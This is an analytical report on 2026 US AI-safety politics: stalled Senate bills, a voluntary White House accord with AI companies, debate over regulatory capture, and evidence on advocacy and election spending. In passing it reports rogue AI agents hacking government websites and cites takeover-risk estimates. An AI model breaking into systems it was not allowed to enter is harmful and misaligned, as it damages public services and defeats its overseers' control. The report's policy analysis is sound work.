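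Several reporters credited the insiders with bringing AI bills to life. In Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the claim is a careful one, that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals. The dates support the word "existing":

- Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill on testing advanced AI in September 2025.
- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had their FRONTIER Act ready in July 2026.
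- Senator Ted Cruz had scheduled a markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess. He cancelled it to concentrate on child safety.
- Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were building on a bill of theirs that a committee had approved in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025.

Coxon therefore can't have caused these bills. The July breach can't have started most of them either, and Obernolte and Trahan must have been negotiating before it, since a bipartisan bill of that scope takes more than a few weeks. The insiders could still have changed how hard lawmakers pushed. Hawley and Blumenthal renewed their demand for a vote a week after the resignation, but their letter to congressional leaders gave a different reason: "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites" had removed any remaining doubts. The letter is good evidence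 that the hacking mattered to them, though they may have understated how much the predictions contributed, because an incident that has already happened is easier to cite than a prediction.

### The Senate talks

The bill with the best prospects came from Thune, the Republican majority leader; Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the bill might appear as early as the following week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft two days after Coxon's post, which is further evidence that the senators had started work before he posted.

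The draft was more ambitious than anything Biden had ordered. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks. Senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of those precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

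Advocates, including RAND's Jeff Alstott, had asked for a power to block releases in 2023, but Biden left it out. By 2026 a Republican majority leader was negotiating over such a power, a sign of how far the discussion had moved. Yet Cruz described the bill as dealing with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Coxon had warned about self-improving AI. Unless the final text also covered loss of control, a company could have complied without addressing what its own employees feared most.

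The senators disagreed over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz distrusted putting much power in the Commerce Department. They also had to win over Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who was not part of the talks. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported her concerns on 11 September, a day after the account of growing momentum. Cantwell opposed a light-touch law and opposed overriding the states if the federal standard was weak.

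That last point was probably the hardest to settle. Republicans wanted a federal law partly to replace a "patchwork" of state ones. Democrats and many safety advocates had helped defeat preemption in 2025 and would not give up California's and New York's laws for something weaker. The FRONTIER Act had the same problem because it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that he was frustrated. Any committee vote would have to wait until the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with a narrower bill for a company-controlled "kill switch", already thought a broader law impossible before the elections and unlikely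 in the lame duck (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

On the day the stall became public, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass his own bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and fails if one senator objects, and Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, did nothing about state laws and would mean legislating in haste. He preferred a role for "independent judges".

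Warner can't have expected to succeed, since major bills hardly ever pass that way over the objections of the committee's chair. The attempt put Cruz on record as blocking a safety bill five weeks before an election. It is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep trying.

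The table sets the main proposals beside the White House accord, which Trump signed on the same day.

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | What the government could do | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft | Take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks | Block some releases, subject to a court challenge | No agreed bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish safety frameworks that deal with catastrophic risk | Supervise through the Commerce Department | Sponsors had released a revised outline |
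| Warner's bill | Write safety plans, give access 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they threaten national security | Set enforceable standards | Blocked in the Senate |
| White House accord | Adopt controls and have them audited | Nothing new | Signed on 29 September |

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections in November, but the new Congress would not meet until January. Many Democrats had said in September that they would deal with AI in 2027, so some had little reason to accept a compromise on Republican terms before then. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on their agenda from the first day. Obernolte and Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that included an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

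These details come from *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which also summarises a *New York Times* report that efforts to regulate AI were gaining support but committees were fighting over which should lead. Such disputes are normal for a new subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

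Lack of time doesn't fully explain the inaction, because in the same weeks the House put three measures on chip exports into its final defence bill. Those measures had agreed texts, committee approval and an argument about China that both parties accepted. The safety bill had no agreed text, and Trump opposed the idea.

The insiders' warnings had produced no federal law by December, but they made members of Congress form an opinion on AI risk and probably moved it up the agenda for 2027. Without Coxon's post, Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune would very likely have been negotiating anyway, with less attention and the same disagreements. Some newer proposals, such as Gallego's committee, would probably have come later or not at all.

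States did more. In September California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up certification for independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors. The legislature must have been working on these bills well before Coxon resigned, so he deserves little credit for them. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### What the accord requires

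Johnson had announced on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. They met over lunch on 29 September. That evening Trump published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he had signed with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk, whose xAI was now part of SpaceX. Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but Amazon did not sign the commitment, and neither did Microsoft.

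Each company promised four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned.
2. An internal team with enough authority to keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they should not enter.
3. An independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. A committee of its board to review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

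The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

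Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would choose someone within days to oversee the agreement. Apart from this oversight, the signatories could choose their own auditors and review the results themselves, much as Anthropic had judged its own tests under its 2023 policy. California could still fine a company for breaking an accord promise if the company had written that promise into the safety framework that the state requires it to publish.

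Most of the four steps were not new. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Several had published safety frameworks, and in 2023 most had promised Biden outside testing. One small difference is that the accord's auditor examines the company's controls as well as the model, which could catch the kind of lax testing that OpenAI's staff had complained about.

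The accord also deserves only limited credit for METR's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, because Amodei and Altman had promised them on 12 September, 17 days before the White House meeting. The accord may have added more for the other signatories. Google and Musk's company had praised Amodei's essay without matching its promises, so it would be a real change if they appointed an outside auditor with full access.

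The accord omits Amodei's central request, a commitment to slow down. Trump said that day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Amodei told reporters that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

Reactions roughly followed the positions people had held before September. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left open other questions about governing frontier AI. Alex Pascal, who runs a centre on internet and society at Harvard, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California,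 doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents.

### Why Trump signed it

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a document that commits companies to monitor the alignment of their models. The signing was less surprising after June, when his officials took Anthropic's models offline, than it would have been after his 2025 speeches alone.

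The alarm in September probably explains why the meeting happened. Johnson announced it a week after Coxon's post, amid questions about extinction, and no other scheduled event required it. But Trump had other reasons to want the companies beside him before an election. Many voters disliked data centres, and on the same day he said the executives had agreed to give local schools more money or reduce energy costs. The hacking of government websites had also embarrassed companies he was praising. The insiders' warnings had spread at the same time as both problems, and nobody outside the White House can say how much each contributed to the decision to meet.

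The insiders had much less influence on the accord's content. Johnson had proposed self-policing before the meeting, and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had suggested that the industry write its own rules first and let Congress "codify some of them" later. The accord follows that order almost exactly and includes the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Republicans who did not want a law could now point to the accord when Democrats asked for one. Johnson talked about the accord on 29 September instead of describing a bill.

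There is little sign that the accord made legislation less likely by relieving the pressure for it. The Senate talks had stalled before Trump signed, over disagreements unrelated to the accord, and Cruz said he was still working on a bill. A future Congress could use the four steps as a starting point, as California used the companies' voluntary frameworks.

Judged by how closely the outcome matched what each of them wanted, the accord was a small gain for Amodei and close to nothing for Coxon. Coxon thought neither of his former employers was acting responsibly, and the people he accused now had the president's approval to supervise themselves.

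### Do executives preach danger for profit?

Many people who distrust the accord also distrust the warnings that came before it. They suspect regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971 when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how sincere people can help. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same bans because they sold more when the shops were shut. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), with researchers who fear extinction as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers.

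The charge comes in several versions. In one, executives want rules that a smaller rival can't afford to follow. In another, talk of extinction is advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The antitrust suit of September adds a third, in which a joint slowdown lets companies stop spending so much to outdo each other. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, raised the companies' finances from the other direction. He asked whether anyone should trust firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to restrain themselves rather than raise the value of their shares. (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

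There is evidence for the charge. The companies commented on the Senate draft before the public could read it, and the draft would have freed them from state laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress on 9 September for national rules, with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation has also varied with the politics. Altman proposed licensing to senators in 2023, but by May 2025, under Trump, he was warning them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Super PACs with backing from OpenAI and Meta had also been attacking safety advocates in the same election season.

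David Sacks made the best-known version of the accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied within days in a public statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The company had supported SB 53, but that law exempts developers below a revenue threshold. He added that Anthropic had praised much of Trump's AI plan, worked with the military, and given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

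His point about SB 53 is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups. His point about customers is weaker, because a start-up that builds an app on Claude differs from one that trains a rival model. A developer just above the threshold would still bear costs that Anthropic had already paid. Giving up Chinese customers shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose money for a policy it believes in, though doing so also helps a company that wants American government contracts.

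The history counts against the idea that executives invented the fear to sell products. Altman, for example, was writing about it before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI product to sell, though he later gained money and attention from it.

Trump unintentionally supplied another argument against the capture theory. In his "hoax" post, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant that the warnings must be false. But if strict rules would ruin the companies, calling for them is a poor way to make money. Defenders of the theory can answer that executives expect mild rules, and the accord so far supports that answer.

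Sincere and cynical executives would both talk about danger, so the talk is weak evidence of either motive. Acts that involve a sacrifice are better evidence. Coxon gave up his shares, which someone trying to raise the shares' value would not do. Several employees endorsed Sanders's bill, which could put them out of work. OpenAI held back a finished model, a sacrifice its rivals did not make, though by then it was facing a lawsuit and had good reason to avoid another breach before selling shares. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and presumably their shares, so they gave up less by making their statements.

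Anthropic's share prospectus is harder to interpret. Duball, citing Reuters, reports that the company told investors its models' ability to act on their own "could increase the potential for harm", and that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so a prospectus is worded more carefully than a blog post. But companies also list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and after the summer of 2026 even a company that didn't believe AI could cause human extinction would have warned about rogue agents.

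The evidence suggests that many insiders believe what they say and that their employers still try to get rules they can accept. Regulatory capture explains the accord's voluntary steps and company-chosen auditors much better than it explains the insiders' fear. It also gives lawmakers a practical reason to consider who would bear the cost of a rule. They can exempt small developers, as California did, and refuse to override state laws until the federal standard is at least as strong.

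## What surveys, experiments and spending figures show

Data on hundreds or thousands of decision makers could show how often advocacy works, which a handful of cases can't. Little such data exists on AI, and apparently nobody has run an experiment on whether warnings of extinction change how legislators vote. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from research on other subjects.

### Experiments on legislators

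The largest experiment on AI measured legislators' interest rather than their votes. Schiff and Schiff, who describe it in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story about AI, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted clicks on links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so stories worked about as well as expert information.

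A scenario such as "AI 2027" may therefore get an office's attention as effectively as a technical paper would. But an aide may have clicked the link, and clicking doesn't commit anyone to anything. The emails also had two themes, neither of which was extinction.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) came closer to measuring decisions. Randomly selected state legislators received research on pending proposals and were more likely to cosponsor them. The main weakness is that the experiment covered only one legislature and mostly bills with little opposition. A page of neutral research can matter a lot to a legislator who has no opinion yet and isn't hearing from lobbyists.

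The best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from Brazil. In an experiment reported in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the letters are cheap, raise money and have no organised opponents, whereas strict AI rules would be expensive and some of the richest companies in the world would oppose them.

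These results broadly fit the cases. RAND had the most success in 2023 with technical details that few officials had a view on, such as the reporting threshold for training runs. The experiments give much less reason to expect that a briefing would win a vote for a ban on superintelligence.

### Surveys of officials

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Most supported federal oversight of AI. Support among Republicans rose from a minority to a majority, most likely because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt poorly informed about AI. Local officials don't write national AI policy, so the surveys are weak evidence about Congress.

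Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with four case studies of debates over AI laws. Fewer than 2% of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States took part in the survey, and those who did probably care more about AI than their colleagues do.

Members of Congress rarely answer academic surveys, so nobody has a reliable figure for how many of them fear that humans will lose control of AI, let alone how many did before the summer of 2026.

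### What ControlAI reports about its briefings

Advocates often report how many people they met. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss the roughly 50 to 70 meetings Akash had in May and June 2023. ControlAI, the nonprofit that drafted the British superintelligence bill, also counts how many politicians publicly support its position after a meeting, a more informative measure.

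*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest figures. By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had about three staff working on Parliament and had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% went on to sign.

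That is an impressive rate for a statement that mentions human extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls staffers and MPs warning that nobody would sign it. But the statement only asks the British government to deliver the "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" it had already promised, whereas ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence.

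lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, had gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI's 125 in 16 months comes to about 94 a year. However, they started the clock in December 2024, while García Martínez, who led the briefings, says they began in September. Counting from then gives about 75 a year, which is still fast. The writers disclosed that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft.

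How quickly a campaign collects signatures is also a poor guide to its results. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign collected signatures from 412 MPs, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the campaign began. By May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment on emergency shutdown powers that the Commons had not yet considered.

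ControlAI's published figures for the United States mostly measure its activity. In about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee on the work, it met 18 members of Congress and briefed staff in more than 90 offices. ControlAI also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. These figures don't show how many members of Congress then supported a ban.

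### Randomising the order of briefings

ControlAI's rate of about one in two does not measure the effect of a briefing. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation, and some would have signed after an email or a word from a colleague. García Martínez also credits outside causes, such as the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

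A campaign could solve most of this problem by choosing at random whom to brief first. It would not have to refuse anyone, and with a small staff some lawmakers have to wait anyway. Suppose 100 lawmakers accept a meeting. The campaign briefs 50 of them, drawn at random, in January and schedules the rest for July. At the end of June it emails the statement to all 100. The numbers below are invented.

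| | Briefed in January | Waiting until July |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | 50 | 50 |
| Signed by the end of June | 25 | 20 |
| Share | 50% | 40% |

The briefing raised the signing rate by an estimated 10 percentage points (50% − 40%). The campaign could truthfully report that 25 of the 50 people it briefed had signed, but only about 5 of those signatures would be due to the briefing.

Even this result would be shaky. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is

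√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −9 to +29 points. To detect an effect of 10 points reliably, a campaign would need nearly 400 lawmakers in each of two groups, which is more in total than Congress has. If briefings were the main reason lawmakers signed, a much smaller trial would be enough. For example, if 50% of briefed lawmakers signed and 10% of the others did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. ControlAI says that most lawmakers it meets have never had anyone explain the extinction risk to them. If so, it could expect a large effect and could test for it with a small trial.

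Lawmakers also talk to each other. García Martínez found that after 40 to 50 had signed, supporters began making introductions and the campaign spread by itself. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), treats cues from colleagues as a source of information in their own right. In a trial, people briefed in January might persuade those waiting until July, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. One remedy would be to randomise whole state legislatures, so that most conversations stayed within one group.

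*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay on how donors might judge such work, explains why trials of this kind have limited use. Nobody can run a trial with human survival as the outcome, so researchers have to use an intermediate one, such as the passage of a law. Most kinds of project are also too few to compare. Fellowships are an exception, because researchers could compare applicants just above the acceptance cutoff with those just below it.

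Researchers could estimate the Horizon fellowship's effect by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. When Founders Pledge evaluated Horizon, it interviewed fellows and people in policy, and reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in public service. But people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy. If most of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in government, Horizon changed less than that record suggests.

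### Counting what members of Congress say

There seems to be no consistent published count of how often members of Congress have mentioned superintelligence or human extinction in their speeches. Such a count could cover every member, including those who refuse meetings and ignore surveys. Stanford University's AI Index counts mentions of AI in general, most of which have nothing to do with extinction. It found 21% more mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024 than in 2023.

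Statements by individual legislators suggest a change. When ControlAI began its campaign, according to lgonza and a co-author, Representative Ted Lieu of California was the only sitting legislator anywhere to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk. In June 2025, a House committee on competition with China heard testimony from a witness who warned of superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, calling superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" in a question responding to that witness. Her question put an advocate's words on the record. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had frightened many of the committee's members.

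Examples like these can mislead because journalists choose the most striking ones. The worries raised at a House roundtable in 2026 were much more varied. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raising the use of AI in the war with Iran and the technology's demand for energy. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) lists economic, geopolitical and ethical concerns as three especially prominent ways of framing AI policy, and does not include extinction among them.

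*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, reports ControlAI's own count of 21 public declarations by British lawmakers that mention AI extinction risk or preventing artificial superintelligence (ASI). ControlAI counts only declarations by lawmakers it has already briefed. This keeps its staff focused, but the count can't show whether the briefings caused the declarations, because nobody counts similar declarations by lawmakers ControlAI never met.

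A keyword search of the Congressional Record would find people who deny the danger from AI as well as people who fear it, and a search of presidential statements would count Trump's claim that AI destroying humanity is a hoax. Members also call many other things existential threats. Somebody would have to read each passage, record whether the speaker agreed with the warning and compare the number who agreed with the number of all speeches about AI. Even then, a jump in September 2026 could reflect the hacking incidents, Jacob Coxon's resignation or both.

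Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. This mix makes the total hard to interpret.

### Lobbying and election money

Companies can afford far more lobbying than the advocates can. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for four companies in 2024: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet (Google's parent), 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. Most probably spent much of their time on taxes, competition law and other subjects. OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring AI lobbying. It reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024.

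The gap in access to ministers is wider still. Using British records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ControlAI mostly approached ordinary members of Parliament, but access to ministers matters because they write the government's bills.

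In the 2026 midterms the two sides were much more evenly matched. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, began with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit but barred it from spending that money on elections.

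The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, which wanted regulation, spent nearly twice as much to support him, about $15 million, but he lost, finishing second. (Sledge's total for both networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million.)

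Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The money may also have influenced legislators elsewhere, which election results can't show. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes industry super PACs' aim of punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules. A state legislator who watched Bores lose might decide not to write a similar bill, or might notice that Lasher won while talking about safety.

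After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, their largest sum on a race of this kind, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, in a good year for Democrats. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

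Super PACs can raise their success rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors used as a model for their own, claimed a success rate of about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Political donors do seem to get more access to lawmakers. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group described the attendees as local donors, 12.5% of offices offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff, compared with 2.4% when it called them local constituents. The experiment didn't track what happened after the meetings, so it can't show whether donors got the laws they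 wanted.

Spending measures how hard each side tried. People spend most when they expect a close fight or fear they are losing, so a large sum can be a sign of weakness. If both sides spend heavily and cancel each other out, the outcome may be the same as if neither had spent anything.

### Whether officials follow voters

Officials might have turned against the AI companies in 2026 simply because voters did. There is good experimental evidence that legislators respond to opinion in their districts when they know what it is. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the district results to a random half of the 70 state House members. Those members were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The study covered only one vote in one state, a weakness similar to that of the briefing experiments.

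Voters' wishes on AI are harder to determine. In the September poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to human relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that finding in the spring, so opinion may have changed since. But both results can be true, because a person can call a danger real when asked about it directly and still rank it last among their concerns.

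Results also depend on whether a survey asks about AI directly or asks people to choose from a list of threats. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, far fewer than chose nuclear war. An advocate and a company lobbyist can therefore both show a senator accurate figures, with the advocate citing the direct question and the lobbyist citing the ranking.

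In November voters were most visibly angry about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that this anger helped Democrats win control of Congress. If lawmakers had only been following voters, they would probably have started with data centres and jobs. Some did, such as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez in March. But the Senate talks in September were about catastrophic risks and who should test models. Cyberattacks may also explain Congress's attention to AI, as the title of IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* suggests.

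Public opinion probably explains why so many members wanted to be seen acting on AI, but not why their bills contained safety frameworks and limits on releasing models, which few voters had heard of. Those ideas came from advocates and companies. ControlAI thinks that a vague dislike of AI is not enough and may do harm, because it leads to laws that don't address superintelligence. The group refuses to support a moratorium on data centres.

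### Estimates of value for money

Miotti and colleagues, who lead the advocacy group ControlAI, estimate that a budget of $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30%. They admit in a note that they reached these probabilities "mostly by gut feeling".

The same note lists six things that would have to go right. ControlAI must keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, its estimates of advertising costs must prove accurate, and it must show that its approach works at the larger scale and keep raising money. Superintelligence must become one of the ten most important issues in the United States and two or three other big countries. Governments must act on a correct understanding of the risk. Either the major powers, including the United States and China,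 must join the ban, or its supporters must be strong enough to deter everyone else.

If the six conditions were independent, each would need a probability of about 68% for the combined probability to reach 10% (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). At 50% each, it would be 1.6%. Success with one condition makes others more likely, which raises the combined probability, but 68% still seems generous for some of them. The Seismic Foundation's ranking suggests that the issue had a long way to go in early 2026, though the alarm that autumn must have helped.

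One reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that it didn't explain why its higher figure was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another replied that people in this community use gut-level probabilities all the time. That is true, but most of them don't use those probabilities to support a request for $50 million a year.

Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, gave readers much more to check. Neyman estimated that an early donation of about $85,000 to $105,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, and that his election would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by two basis points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.) The cost of each basis point is then:

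$8.5 million to $10.5 million ÷ 2 ≈ $4 million to $5 million

The first of the two estimates depends mostly on the price of changing one vote. Neyman used $300, three times a rule of thumb for an ordinary campaign. Reasonable alternatives would put the cost of a percentage point between about $36,000 and $380,000. Neyman also took off 10% in case donations to Bores led his opponents to spend more, and those opponents eventually spent more than $8 million.

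The estimate applied only to early, modest donations. At the same rate, Public First's $15 million would have raised Bores's chance by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Two months before the primary, Neyman thought a very close result had become more likely (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, 2026). Bores's defeat doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since candidates with a good chance often lose. The second number, a benefit of two basis points, looks weaker now because it depends on how much better Bores would have been than the winner, Lasher, who also supported AI safety.

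Any estimate of this kind also needs a figure for how much political action reduces the danger. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a tentative guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. The difference is 38 percentage points, or 3,800 basis points. If ControlAI's ban had that effect, the cost of each basis point for one year's budget would be:

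$50 million ÷ (chance of success × 3,800)

| Chance that the money secures a ban | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| 10% | About $130,000 |
| 1% | About $1.3 million |
| 0.1% | About $13 million |
| 0.01% | About $130 million |

ControlAI looks about 30 times better value than Neyman's estimate for Bores on the first row, and about 30 times worse on the last. Donors cannot tell from any survey or experiment so far which row is right. A randomised trial of briefings would help estimate only the first step, whether meetings lead lawmakers to give their support.

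All the rows also leave out the chance of doing harm. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* argues for moving money from research to advocacy, but concedes that advocacy can backfire by making AI policy partisan or by entrenching bad rules in law. A donor using this formula in 2010 would have counted the good that warnings about AI might do, but missed their part in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.
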